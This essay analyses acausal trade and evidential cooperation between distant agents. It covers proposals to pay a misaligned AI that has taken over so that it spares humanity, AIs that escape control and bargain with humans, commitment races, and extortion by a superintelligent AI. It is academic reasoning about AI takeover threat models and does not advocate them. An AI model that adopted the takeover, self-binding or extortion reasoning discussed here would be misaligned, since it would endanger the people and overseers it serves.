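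*Acausal trade*, the first in a series of posts on the subject, describes a simple model in which agents sit in separate rooms and never meet. Each agent exists only with some probability. An agent can act only in its own room, where it may give up some of what it wants in order to produce what another agent wants.

Suppose the collector can give up a star for an agent in another room, who will provide rows of stars in return, but only if it predicts that the collector pays. Let c be the star's value to the collector and b the value of what it gets back. If the other agent exists with probability e and predicts correctly with probability a, an evidential decision theorist in the collector's position should pay when

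e × b × (2a − 1) > c.

If the partner has a 50 per cent chance of existing and offers ten stars' worth for one, the collector gains on average only if the partner's predictions are right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, the collector gains nothing on average, even from a perfect predictor. A causal decision theorist won't give up a star, because the partner has already made its prediction, as in Newcomb's problem.

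### What each side has to know

Acausal trade demands much more knowledge than ECL. Somebody has to be able to predict this collector, and the collector has to know that they can, what they want and how they would respond. In exchange, the two minds needn't be alike. A collector that makes decisions quite differently from the owners could still trade with owners who understood it well enough. Cheating fails because the partner foresees it and withholds payment. (The same foresight could help someone make threats.)

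An agent can predict another more easily if it has the other's program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another, perhaps an AI whose source code it knows. The paper suggests that this could make trust and cooperation easier. If both sides simulate, though, A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Programs can avoid this by searching for proofs instead. If each program helps whenever it can prove that the other will help, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs can both find their proofs and help each other.

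Traders beyond the reach of each other's signals cannot exchange source code. They would have to work out which minds exist elsewhere and how those minds make decisions, and they might not manage this in enough detail to identify those that would cheat.

### A bargain between possible winners

The collector may find it easier to predict what the people it defeated would have done if they had won. *Even if we lose, we win* proposes a bargain based on this, though its writer is only about 50 per cent confident in the argument.

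The essay starts with Alice and Bob, who have $10 each and value money logarithmically. A fair coin decides which of them gets another $10. To each of them, this gamble is worth the same as having $14.14 for certain. Before the toss, both would therefore like to agree that the winner will give the loser $5, which leaves each with $15 for certain. The essay claims that they don't need to make this agreement if they know each other's source code. The winner can pay after the toss because the loser would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, but only to someone who would also pay.

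The same reasoning applies to the earlier fight over the galaxy, which the owners have a 10 per cent chance of winning. Each side again values its share at the square root of that share. If the owners get a tenth of the galaxy and the collector gets the rest whichever side wins, the outcome is worth √0.1 to the owners and √0.9 to the collector.

| | Owners | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 0.10 | 0.90 |
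| Owners get a tenth whoever wins | 0.32 | 0.95 |

Both sides gain, and the owners triple their expected value. If both had linear values, neither would gain. If the collector's values rose with the square of its share, it would refuse, because nine tenths for certain would be worth only 0.81 to it. *Even if we lose, we win* draws the same conclusion about any AI that prefers gambles this way.

However, only one side needs diminishing returns. Suppose only the collector's values are linear. If the owners settle for 9 per cent in every case, they get 0.30 instead of 0.10, and the collector gets 0.91 instead of 0.90. In effect, the owners are buying insurance. A commenter on *Even if we lose, we win* objects that the total amount of utopia across all the outcomes hasn't increased, so "even if we win we lose". The writer accepts this but replies that people buy insurance even though it lowers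 their expected wealth.

Under the bargain, the owners get a tenth in every case, which is worth 0.32 to them, so their loss from ceding control to the collector falls from 1 to zero. Much of that fall comes from the owners having less when they win, since k drops from 1 to 0.32. They still have reason to resist the collector, because their share depends on how likely they were to win. If they had raised that chance to 40 per cent, they would get 0.63 in every case, whereas owners who would have surrendered in every possible outcome have nothing to trade with.

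### Owners who won somewhere else

After the collector wins, it needs a reason to give resources to owners who appear to have lost. On the Everett interpretation, the owners may have won in other branches, where they control a galaxy that they can partly fill with rows of stars. The collector then has real trading partners, although it can't reach them. If only one outcome is real, the winning owners never existed. Giving resources to the losing owners would then be like handing over $100 after the coin lands tails in the counterfactual mugging, which only an updateless agent would do.

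Even if the branches are real, owners who give themselves a 10 per cent chance of winning may not have won in 10 per cent of them. Suppose the owners use the same weapon design in every branch and don't know whether it works. They win in nearly every branch if it does, but otherwise they lose in nearly every branch, and the collector finds almost no owners who can give it anything. *Even if we lose, we win* acknowledges this problem in the case of AI. People might give themselves a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that shares their values, yet pursue the same hopeless plan in almost every branch.

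As a remedy, the essay proposes that researchers choose their plan with a quantum random number generator, so that they try different plans in different branches. This would help only if some of the available plans would work. A commenter doubts that randomizing would make much difference in a case where the collector put the chance of success at 1 in 10²⁵.

### Paying AIs that spare their makers

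An AI that only wants more paperclips has linear values, so it will give up a planet only for the prospect of more than a planet in return. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that future humans offer it exactly that. The plan has three steps:

1. If humans build an AI that shares their values and go on to settle much of the universe, they run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI.
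2. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the humans watch what it does. It should leave the inhabitants in peace and rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and it should do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
3. If it does, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

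A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the inhabitants, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed, but would still give two planets to an AI that left some humans permanently alive and free.

Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick, despite the title, because humans in the worlds where they succeed give up resources on behalf of those in the worlds where they fail. He regards it as essentially acausal trade, described in a way that is easier to think about. Critics in the comments argue that the simulations add nothing, since a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi agrees that an AI that maximises expected value would see no difference between humans giving ten planets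 in each of a million simulations and giving ten million planets in one. He would still run the million, because the first AI to take over may not reason so carefully, and a high chance of being in a simulation might sway it more.

For an AI that does reason carefully, the price depends on how often humans win. If sparing humanity costs the AI an amount c and humans win with probability p, the winners have to pay more than

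c × (1 − p) / p.

At 10 per cent, that is nine planets for each planet spared, so a total payment of ten would be enough.

An AI that spares Earth may give up far more than a planet. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could kill everyone by taking the sun's energy, and that using the energy close at hand might let it expand sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise slip out of range. According to Matolcsi, Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of range. Rival aliens might also claim some of the rest, and Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one hundred-millionth. If humans keep control of the future 10 per cent of the time, they would have to give the AI about one eleven-millionth of everything they control in those cases to make up for that loss. Matolcsi thinks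 humanity would give up about one ten-millionth in trades of this kind, because enough people would want to save their friends and families.

The winners might no longer want to keep their promise to the AI. One commenter compares Matolcsi's commitment to a child's promise to spend a future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answers that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the money on action figures. The commenter isn't persuaded, because money has diminishing returns for people today, whereas future utilitarians might have a good use for every planet. The AI can't know who is right, so it would have to discount the offer. If it thought the winners had a one-in-three chance of keeping the promise, it would need an offer three times as large.

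### Whether the winners could afford it

Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares, who had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that a misaligned AI will share the universe only if that gets it more of what it wants, not out of fellow feeling for other sophisticated reasoners. If humans build an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep a bargain, they would have built it either way, so it gains nothing by keeping the bargain. If they could read its mind well enough to tell, they could probably have built an AI that shared their values instead.

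I find this convincing for deals between an AI and the people who release it. In Matolcsi's plan, humans who won in other branches would compensate the AI instead, and Soares had other objections to that. His main one was that there may be too few such humans. If turning defeat into victory would have taken 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the branches where humans won would amount to about 1 part in 4 × 10²² of those where they lost. The winners would then struggle to secure a single star for the losers, even if they traded away everything they had.

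Matolcsi and another commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with Soares's own work on AI safety. They argued that if decades of chance events, including whether Soares was ever born, could change humanity's prospects by so little, his career could hardly matter either. Soares replied that people's choices can matter even when physics fixes the outcome. He agreed that 75 such events would very likely have been enough if they had started fifty years ago, but guessed that they would no longer be enough to save a world already doomed.

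A lot depends on how long ago the winners' history split from the losers'. People whose history split off last week are almost the same people as the losers who died and would care about them most, but nearly all of them lost too. If the split came a century ago, many more may have won, but they would also have far more lost populations to choose from and might not pick this one.

Soares also doubted that the winners would know what to offer the AIs. Some AIs would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and the winners wouldn't know which kind had killed the people they hoped to save. Matolcsi answers that the winners could simulate how civilisations come to build misaligned AIs, then devote resources to each goal in proportion to how often it appeared. A paperclip maximiser could then expect some paperclips in return for sparing its makers, even if most of the resources the winners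 gave went towards other goals.

Matolcsi proposed a bet, and while they were settling the terms, Soares withdrew his claim that winners couldn't distinguish civilisations that had really existed from the vast number that merely might have. He accepted that they could, for example, wait until a young species in their own part of space was about to launch a misaligned AI. But he still thought the scheme amounted to an AI selling its makers to aliens, whose reasons for buying might be strange. He expected any future that humans got this way to be weird rather than nice.

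Another critic of Soares's original essay accepts that decision theory won't get humans a large part of the universe, but thinks misaligned AIs are still fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what existing humans want. Soares's argument about large shares doesn't rule this out. By his own estimate of the share that one star represents, a trillionth would be tens of billions of stars.

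A trillionth of an AI's resources might still not be enough to keep anyone alive. If leaving people on Earth delays the AI's expansion, a trillionth covers less than an hour of delay at Matolcsi's upper estimate of the loss, and about two days at Ord's figure. A millionth would cover a century or more. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth might find that it loses less by scanning people's brains, using the planet and reviving them later. It might also kill many people while taking over because, as Matolcsi admits, losing part of a ten-planet reward would matter little to an AI in a race with its rivals.

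### A planet and the rest of the universe

How much a spared planet is worth depends on where the ceding party's values level off, not just on whether they have diminishing returns. The table counts everything within the holder's reach as 1 and uses Soares's figure for a star. The last column is for people who only want to keep living in their own solar system, and assumes that what the holder gives back includes their home.

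| Share given back | Linear values | Square-root values | Values satisfied by home |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 × 10⁻²³ | 5 × 10⁻¹² | close to 1 |
| A trillionth | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | close to 1 |
| A millionth | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | close to 1 |
| A tenth | 0.1 | 0.32 | close to 1 |

For the people in the last column, almost all that matters is whether an AI spares Earth, so even a small chance that the people who won in other branches will give the AI something in return could be worth a great deal. Sparing Earth hardly changes t for the people in the other two columns. They need something like the tenth in the square-root bargain, which requires that the people who won control a sizeable share of the branches and that the AI is willing to trade at that scale.

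One person can hold both kinds of values. Matolcsi gives weight to total utilitarianism, the view that total welfare should be as high as possible, and thinks losing the rest of the universe would be a huge tragedy even if Earth survived. He supports the plan because he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die. The plan is a bad deal on the utilitarian view, because if humans have a 10 per cent chance of winning, they give up ten planets a tenth of the time and save one planet the rest of the time. On average, they lose one planet and save 0.9.

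The commenters on his essay disagree about which of these losses to emphasise. One thinks that describing an AI takeover in terms of billions of deaths badly understates the harm, because losing humanity's whole future would be much worse. Another also cares mostly about the long-term future, but isn't sure that most people would think it extremely bad if humans kept the solar system and an AI had everything else.

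## Whether those who gain control would cooperate, and with whom

The collector would take part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) only if it cares about what happens beyond its own region and its decision theory counts correlated choices as a reason to act. Unless it is updateless, it also has to be ignorant of what the distant agents have done. Its decisions also have to correlate with those of agents who want something other than rows of stars. If any of these conditions fails, the former owners can hope only for kindness or some other kind of trade.

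### Values that reach far enough

Finnveden warns that AIs might not have universe-wide values by default. For example, an AI might want a high score in its own records, or value only the rows of stars it has arranged itself, and distant agents would then have nothing to offer it.

Only part of what some agents value will concern distant places. Suppose the collector divides the galaxy nine to one between local and universe-wide concerns. Only the universe-wide concerns give the collector a reason to take part in ECL, and if a fifth of their tenth goes to other values, those values get 2 per cent of the galaxy. Finnveden hasn't worked out whether such agents would have more difficulty influencing agents whose values are wholly universe-wide.

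### A decision theory that responds to correlation

An evolved species might cooperate without having settled the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* points out that citizens vote in the hope that others will too, even though they know their own vote will probably make no difference and won't cause anyone else to vote. The commenter attributes this to instincts that evolved in social groups, and expects distant aliens to have similar ones. But people also vote from duty or habit, which would not lead them to give up resources to benefit distant aliens. An AI did not evolve in social groups, though it may learn human habits from what people have written.

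Tests of language models offer more direct evidence about AIs. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes capability questions, whose answers no decision theorist disputes, and attitude questions, which ask what an agent should do when decision theories disagree. Attitudes varied a good deal between models from several companies, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give answers more in line with evidential decision theory on the attitude questions.

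Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones. The link between skill and evidential attitudes may have continued, which would make a highly capable holder more likely to meet this condition. But the link could also have come from how developers happened to train the best models.

A model's answers are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it controlled a galaxy. The model may take one box in Newcomb's problem because its training data contained many arguments for doing so. It may sincerely favour evidential reasoning but doubt that its choices correlate with those of aliens, or not care what aliens do. An AI that has taken control may also have thought about the question for far longer than any test allows, or have built a successor that reasons differently. Still, the variation between models suggests that training affects their attitudes, so developers may be able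 to influence them.

### Knowing what others want but not what they did

Finnveden points out that information can reduce an evidential decision theorist's power, because such an agent can influence only what it hasn't yet learned about. But the agent also needs information, because it can't help distant agents without some idea of what they want. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a companion piece to Chi and Aldred's essay, notes a similar puzzle, which is that learning a lot about a partner seems to help in acausal trade but do harm in ECL. The companion piece suggests that the two cases probably involve learning different kinds of things.

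In practice, the collector may find it hard to learn what other agents value without also learning whether they cooperate. It might simulate a thousand young civilisations to see what they come to value, and if it lets the simulations keep running, it will also see which of them share their resources. Even without simulations, it might think about how other agents reason and unexpectedly work out what they decide.

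A simple model shows how quickly influence can shrink. Suppose the collector has no idea what fraction of agents share, treats every fraction as equally likely, and counts its own decision as one more observation. Before it has seen anyone else decide, sharing means that another agent shares with probability two thirds, while keeping means one third, so its influence is 1/3. After it has watched n agents, its influence over each of the rest is

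1 / (n + 3),

whatever those n agents did. After 997 simulations, its influence is one in a thousand.

This loss of influence might not matter. When there are enough distant agents, cooperation depends on the collector's influence over agents with other values relative to its influence over other collectors, and in this model both shrink by the same factor. Cooperation fails if the collector learns what nearly everyone did, or if its research reduces its influence over agents with other values much more than its influence over other collectors.

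### Correlation with agents who want other things

Oesterheld argues that rationality and values vary independently, so we should expect agents who accept evidential reasoning to have many different values. Finnveden makes a similar argument about two groups of people who care about the long-term future. Upside-focused people mainly want to bring about good things, and downside-focused people mainly want to prevent bad ones, such as suffering. The argument for helping the other group is almost the same for both, so a person's values might have little effect on how they respond to it. He adds that people in both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways.

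Finnveden also gives a counterargument. Most of what anyone knows about how people respond to ECL comes from seeing what people decide, so a particular decision may be evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar and in especially similar situations. Having the same values may be part of being similar. He is uncertain, but guesses that his decisions provide at least a tenth as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share his.

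DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AIs do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents could plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. If he is right, the collector could accept the rest of the case for ECL and still keep all its stars.

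Jim's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues for the same conclusion. He accepts that, in theory, people should practise ECL, but denies that it should change which problems they work on. He considers DiGiovanni's version of the argument better and warns that he states his own views more strongly than he holds them.

Jim argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen evidence that leads them to similar beliefs about whether they are linked. If two agents meet all these conditions, he thinks the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or design. Similarly, biologists think two animals that look and behave exactly alike are more likely to be related than to be products of convergent evolution. A common origin also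 shapes what agents value, so Jim concludes that linked agents will mostly value similar things.

In Jim's thought experiment, Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch against either herself as she was before lunch or a stranger from elsewhere in the universe who accepts the same decision theory. The earlier Alice is clearly more likely to make the same choice as the later Alice, and she also shares her values.

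Oesterheld's point about rationality and values doesn't answer this, because agents who reason alike might still tend to want the same things even if every combination of values and reasoning exists somewhere. Similarly, people of any religion can play kabaddi, but two players are more likely than two random people to share a religion, because they are more likely to have grown up in the same part of the world.

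Supporters of ECL can reply that capable agents should come to reason in similar ways. If one way of reasoning is correct, capable agents from anywhere should tend to find it, and even if none is, the ways that succeed should spread. This seems more plausible for a superintelligent collector than for Alice, whose response to an argument may depend on her mood or on who presents it. However, convergence on evidential decision theory wouldn't meet Jim's standards, because the agents would also have to reach similar beliefs about their links to one another.

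Jim also argues that links between decisions are fragile. He might examine the conditions for a link in detail on a day when he felt ambitious, but dismiss the idea and defect on another, so he may not be linked even to his own past self. But this fragility weakens links with everyone. If the collector's influence over other collectors and its influence over strangers both fall by nine tenths, the ratio between them stays the same, whereas the argument about origins lowers it.

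How far it does so depends on what fraction of the agents who share the collector's values also share its origin. Suppose the collector has an influence of 1 over its near-copies and 0.0001 over any agent with a different origin, whatever that agent values. If one in a million of the agents who love rows of stars is a near-copy, the collector's average influence over them is about 0.000101, hardly more than its influence over agents with a different origin. If one in a hundred is, the average is about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times as much. Finnveden thinks most of his own influence is over agents outside his exact position, because a little evidence about a very large number of agents outweighs strong evidence about a few. Agents with simple values, such as a wish for as much pleasure as possible, may therefore have better prospects for cooperation than the collector, because many kinds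 of mind could come to want pleasure, while a love of rows of stars may nearly always have the same origin.

Jim also objects that even if some agents linked with Alice do have other values, they would be the particular agents who became linked with her by one of the narrow routes, so their values need not resemble those of evidential reasoners in general. If she helped a broad range of agents, she might mostly help those whose choices have nothing to do with hers. To find the agents who are linked with her, she would need simulations detailed enough to track how tiny accidents change what people decide, and these would probably use more resources than she could gain. He concludes that she should simply pursue her own values.

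The resources needed to run simulations would matter much less to a holder that controlled a galaxy, although running them might show it what its partners had done. Broadly popular goods also reduce the need to find the right partners. Producing consensium requires much less correlation than exchanging idiosyncratic goods, so DiGiovanni's objection weakens the case for such exchanges much more than the case for cooperating on consensium.

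Some supporters of ECL have suggested betting that our choices are highly correlated with other agents' choices, because our choices matter more if many others go with them. A reader of Finnveden replies that this is a reason to assume correlations with agents who aren't exact copies of us, but that those agents may still share our values. The wager would then give us no reason to do anything except pursue our own values.

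### Partners in unlike situations

Agents on different worlds rarely face matching choices. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests a procedure that very different agents could follow. Each agent looks for a joint plan that every agent would expect to gain from, given how much its own decision to follow the procedure raises the chance that others follow it too. The argument for following the procedure is the same whatever an agent's circumstances, so agents in different situations might respond to it in similar ways.

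In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. If each one's participation raises the probability of the other's by 50 percentage points, the plan might have Bob send $2.33. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about 17 cents, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, also about 17 cents.

In a larger example, one AI wants paperclips and another, in a distant region, wants staples. The paperclip AI can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, and the staple AI can make one paperclip with the resources it needs for one staple. If each has an influence of 0.1 over the other, no plan benefits both. The paperclip AI would want more than ten paperclips in return for giving up one to make six staples, but the staple AI would make at most 0.6 of a paperclip in return for those staples.

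Suppose instead that there are equally huge numbers of both kinds of AI. Each AI has an influence of 0.2 over others of its own kind and 0.1 over AIs of the other kind. Let every paperclip AI give up one paperclip to make six staples, while every staple AI gives up k staples to make k paperclips. The paperclip AIs gain if 0.1k is greater than 0.2, so k must be more than 2. The staple AIs gain if 0.1 × 6 is greater than 0.2k, so k must be less than 3. If k is 2.5, both kinds gain.

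More generally, a suitable plan exists when

r₁ × r₂ × g₁ × g₂ > 1.

For each side, r is its influence over the other kind divided by its influence over its own, and g is the number of units it can produce for the other side per unit it gives up. In the example, the product of both sides' r and g is 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 1.5. The size of the two groups doesn't matter, because the larger group can give less per member. But each side needs to know the numbers and influences involved, and Finnveden acknowledges that uncertainty about them would make fair deals harder to find.

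In the formula, the other side's attitude matters as much as the collector's. If r is one tenth on both sides, a plan works only if g₁ × g₂ is more than 100, and if r is zero on either side, no plan works.

In *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, Finnveden expects human decisions to correlate less with those of misaligned AIs than with those of evolved aliens, because AI minds are less like human minds. He says he might change his mind on reflection. Humans could even have more influence over the average AI than over the average evolved being if humans and many AIs accept evidential reasoning but few other evolved beings do.

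If an AI gains control of the resources, the same reasoning suggests that its closest partners will be other AIs. This could be bad for the former owners, since a misaligned AI that cooperates mainly with other misaligned AIs may serve many values without serving theirs. Their best hope may be that it also cooperates with distant AIs that faithfully serve the species that made them. Those AIs could think like the AI that gained control and face similar choices, while having the values of an evolved species, and some of those species may want what the former owners want.

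A holder also has reason to favour widely held concerns. Finnveden suggests that more aliens may share a person's concern about suffering than their complex vision of a good future. If ten times as many agents share the concern, but their decisions correlate with that person's only half as closely on average, ECL makes reducing suffering five times as important relative to promoting the vision. Owners who mainly want to prevent suffering could therefore expect more from a cooperating holder than owners with a complex vision could.

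Some agents may cooperate at others' expense. Finnveden describes three players, two of whom can each press a button that gives the other $3 but costs the presser and the third player $1 each. If both press, each gains $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player also has a button, which costs him $1 and gives the other two $1 each. If all three press, they gain only $3 in total, which is too little to give the first two at least $2 each and leave the third no worse off than if nobody had cooperated, so the first two would rather leave him out. Distant agents who share the owners' values could end up in the third player's position if the collector and its partners want things that the owners consider bad.

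### Shaping a successor beforehand

People who might lose control could try to influence what kind of agent replaces them. Forethought's *Project Ideas* considers ways to make misaligned AIs deal better with aliens or humans, especially through exchanges that benefit the other side without much disadvantage to the AI. For instance, if misaligned AIs escaped and had a credible chance of taking over, but humanity still had a chance of stopping them, both sides could do better by reaching an agreement than by fighting.

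One proposal Finnveden lists is to avoid giving AIs values that make such dealings go worse. Spite is an example, because a spiteful agent counts other agents' gains as losses. If spite lowered the collector's weight on others' values from 0.45 to 0.25, the collector would give up a unit only if others gained at least 4, instead of about 2.2. A rigid unwillingness to compromise could do just as much harm. An AI that refused on principle to make a galaxy slightly worse by its own standard would reject even the hybrid societies from which both sides gained 35 per cent.

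Developers could also try to stop AIs from making bad early decisions, which should be easier to influence than decisions in the distant future. In a commitment race, an AI might bind itself before it has thought enough because it fears others will commit first. Finnveden suggests that ECL might discourage this, since an agent that commits hastily risks leaving everyone worse off to get a better bargain. He also wonders whether developers should keep early AI systems from thinking about acausal reasoning until both the AIs and humans are more competent, because an AI might otherwise learn something that removes its reason to cooperate.

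Developers could also encourage AIs to practise ECL, but teaching an AI a complete decision theory would mean choosing one while philosophers still disagree about which is right. They might do better to train particular responses, such as cooperating with a near-copy, and leave the rest to an AI that is good at philosophy. This approach would help other values only if the AI went on to cooperate with agents less like itself.

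The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed "value porosity", which means making an AI's values depend partly on what other agents want. Others could then win some consideration from it using few resources, even if its main goal was to arrange stars. Porosity could raise t for the former owners if the AI responded to agents who shared their values. But the AI might respond mainly to other misaligned AIs, or to agents whose wishes the owners found abhorrent, so the designers would have to decide which agents should influence it.

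### Telling which changes would help

A more ambitious idea is to give an AI values that distant misaligned AIs would approve of, in case it escapes control. If human decisions correlate with those AIs' decisions, giving an AI such values would be evidence that they do something similar for human values. Finnveden thinks this could be valuable, but finds it very difficult to tell which changes would make things better or worse. His essay *ECL with AI* discusses the problem.

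Nobody knows what distant AIs want, but developers could make their own AI better at achieving whatever it values, which similar AIs elsewhere might welcome. This would harm the ceding party if that party considered what the AI would do with a galaxy worse than leaving it empty, or if greater competence made the AI more likely to take over.

Giving the AI some human values would avoid having to guess what distant AIs want. But human values are complex, and developers who could give the AI a significant part of them could perhaps also make it safe to control, which would be much better for humans.

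The same change to an AI can also help some ceding parties and hurt others. Encouraging ECL would give more of the galaxy to values that many powerful agents hold. Owners who shared those values would benefit, but owners who had hoped for some kindness from the AI might lose out if it spent those resources on distant partners instead. The effects of reducing spite are easier to predict, because the AI would have less reason to harm anyone, whatever they valued and whether or not they could offer anything in return.

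## Threats and other ways cooperation can destroy value

A collector with no spite may still find it worthwhile to hurt other agents, because they might give it resources not to. Extortion and trade need much the same abilities. The collector has to know what another agent cares about, and that agent has to believe the collector will do what it says. Unbreakable contracts, or programs that others can read, would make both its promises and its threats more believable.

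A threatener demands concessions in return for not doing something it would have no reason to do if nobody could make concessions. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, thinks it would be quite difficult for an AI to tell threats from mutually beneficial trades. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust also applies here, since the victim may not know what the other side would have done without the prospect of concessions.

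### When a threat pays

Suppose allies who share the owners' values control a second galaxy, as large as the collector's. The collector has no interest in misery, but it commits to filling a hundredth of its own galaxy with suffering people unless the allies hand over a tenth of theirs. The allies count that much suffering as a loss of 0.3. Compared with no threat, the results are:

| | Collector | Allies |
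|---|---|---|
| The allies give in | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| The allies refuse and the collector carries out the threat | −0.01 | −0.30 |

Once the collector has committed itself, the allies lose less by giving in. If they give in with probability p, the collector gains on average when 0.1p > 0.01(1 − p), or when p is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). A threat that takes few resources to carry out can therefore be worth making even if it usually fails.

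If the allies give in, a tenth of a galaxy changes hands, but if they refuse and the collector carries out its threat, both sides lose. Once they refuse, the collector would do better to drop the threat and keep its hundredth of a galaxy, so well-informed allies will believe the threat only if the collector can't back down or has a reputation to protect. When a threat is carried out, it is therefore usually because one side misjudged the other. The allies may mistake a binding commitment for a bluff, or the collector may underestimate how stubborn they are.

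The former owners have nothing left to hand over, but they suffer because allies who share their values still have something to lose. If the allies give in nine times out of ten, h is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12 for owners with universe-wide values. Owners who care only about their old galaxy don't count what the allies hand over, so for them h is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

Extortion can be ruinous even if nobody carries out a threat. Allies who gave up a tenth of their remaining resources with each threat would control less than half of their galaxy after seven threats. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion without taking any back.

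Staying in control wouldn't protect the owners either. Because they mind misery and would still hold their galaxy, others could extort resources from them by threatening to create misery, which lowers k. The same threat wouldn't work on the collector, because it doesn't mind misery.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

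Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences can get into the same kind of race. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats, whatever led to those threats. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. The order depends on whether an agent learns about the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. An agent in a distant galaxy could learn about a commitment by predicting it.

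Agents can end up fighting even if each only wants to resist bullying. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs separately commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In Treutlein's three-agent example, where the two solutions favour different sides, one side would demand two thirds of the gain and the other half, so their demands would add up to more than the whole gain.

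The agents would have done better to think longer and learn about each other before committing, but each had a reason to hurry. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and an agent has to decide how much to think before doing so. This is a problem for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), because the owners had reason to want a collector that commits to sharing before it learns too much, but a collector that commits so early may also commit to terms that others will fight over.

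One objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code and could be harder to retaliate against. It might also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents. People do threaten and fight one another, especially where no authority can stop them. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he worries that an AI with its makers' values might fight agents with other values across the multiverse, and that its makers would then wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

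*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but kept the much weaker claim that the proposed solution might stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

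### Greenblatt and Dai on extortion and trade

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, discussed whether acausal dealings would make a universe controlled by misaligned AI better or worse. Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that trade would create more value than threats and commitment races would destroy, partly because carrying out threats wastes resources. He thought it unlikely that agents extort more than 5 per cent of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them. He guessed that marginal gains from trade were worth about 10 per cent of the value of our universe. He said he was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

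Dai worried that a misaligned AI would compete with humanity's descendants, and with other civilisations whose values we prefer. For example, agents who can predict distant AIs might be able to manipulate them, and a misaligned AI could do so first. Greenblatt called this a reasonable concern but thought the competition mattered less than the gains from trade, because he doubted that much of the value from our perspective comes from extorting others.

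One of his two percentages can't simply be subtracted from the other, because someone still uses the extorted resources. Carrying out a threat, however, can put resources to harmful use. Greenblatt suggested that the worst use of a unit of computing might be about five times as bad as the best use is good. At that ratio, carried-out threats that used 2 per cent of resources in the worst possible way would cancel a 10 per cent gain from trade.

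Dai also argued that our universe is so small compared with everything else that most of the good or harm a civilisation does may come from its acausal influence elsewhere. A misaligned AI would probably make things worse there, whereas a civilisation with good values would probably improve them. The harm the AI did elsewhere could far outweigh any good it did here as a result of trade.

Greenblatt replied that influence should be proportional to how much other agents care about what a civilisation does with its resources. A civilisation that controls little can do little good directly, but it also has little to offer others or threaten them with, so its small size doesn't make acausal influence more important than direct effects. Acausal influence could matter more if distant agents cared more about our universe than whoever controlled it did. He thought this kind of difference made it reasonably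 likely that most value or disvalue comes from acausal trade.

The reply limits what threats can achieve as well as what trade can, since the allies would never give up more than 0.3 to prevent a loss of 0.3. But if resources can do far more harm than good, a threatener can demand far more than a trader could gain with the same resources.

The two still disagreed. Dai was less optimistic about commitment races and gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. His best guess was that control by misaligned AI would be worse than nothing, though he was very uncertain.

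### Why suffering-focused views have more to fear

Suppose carried-out threats use 1 per cent of all resources to create misery, and everyone uses the rest as well as possible. If the misery is as bad as the best use of the same resources is good, total value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the maximum. If it is ten times as bad, the total is 0.89. If it is a hundred times as bad, the total is −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe.

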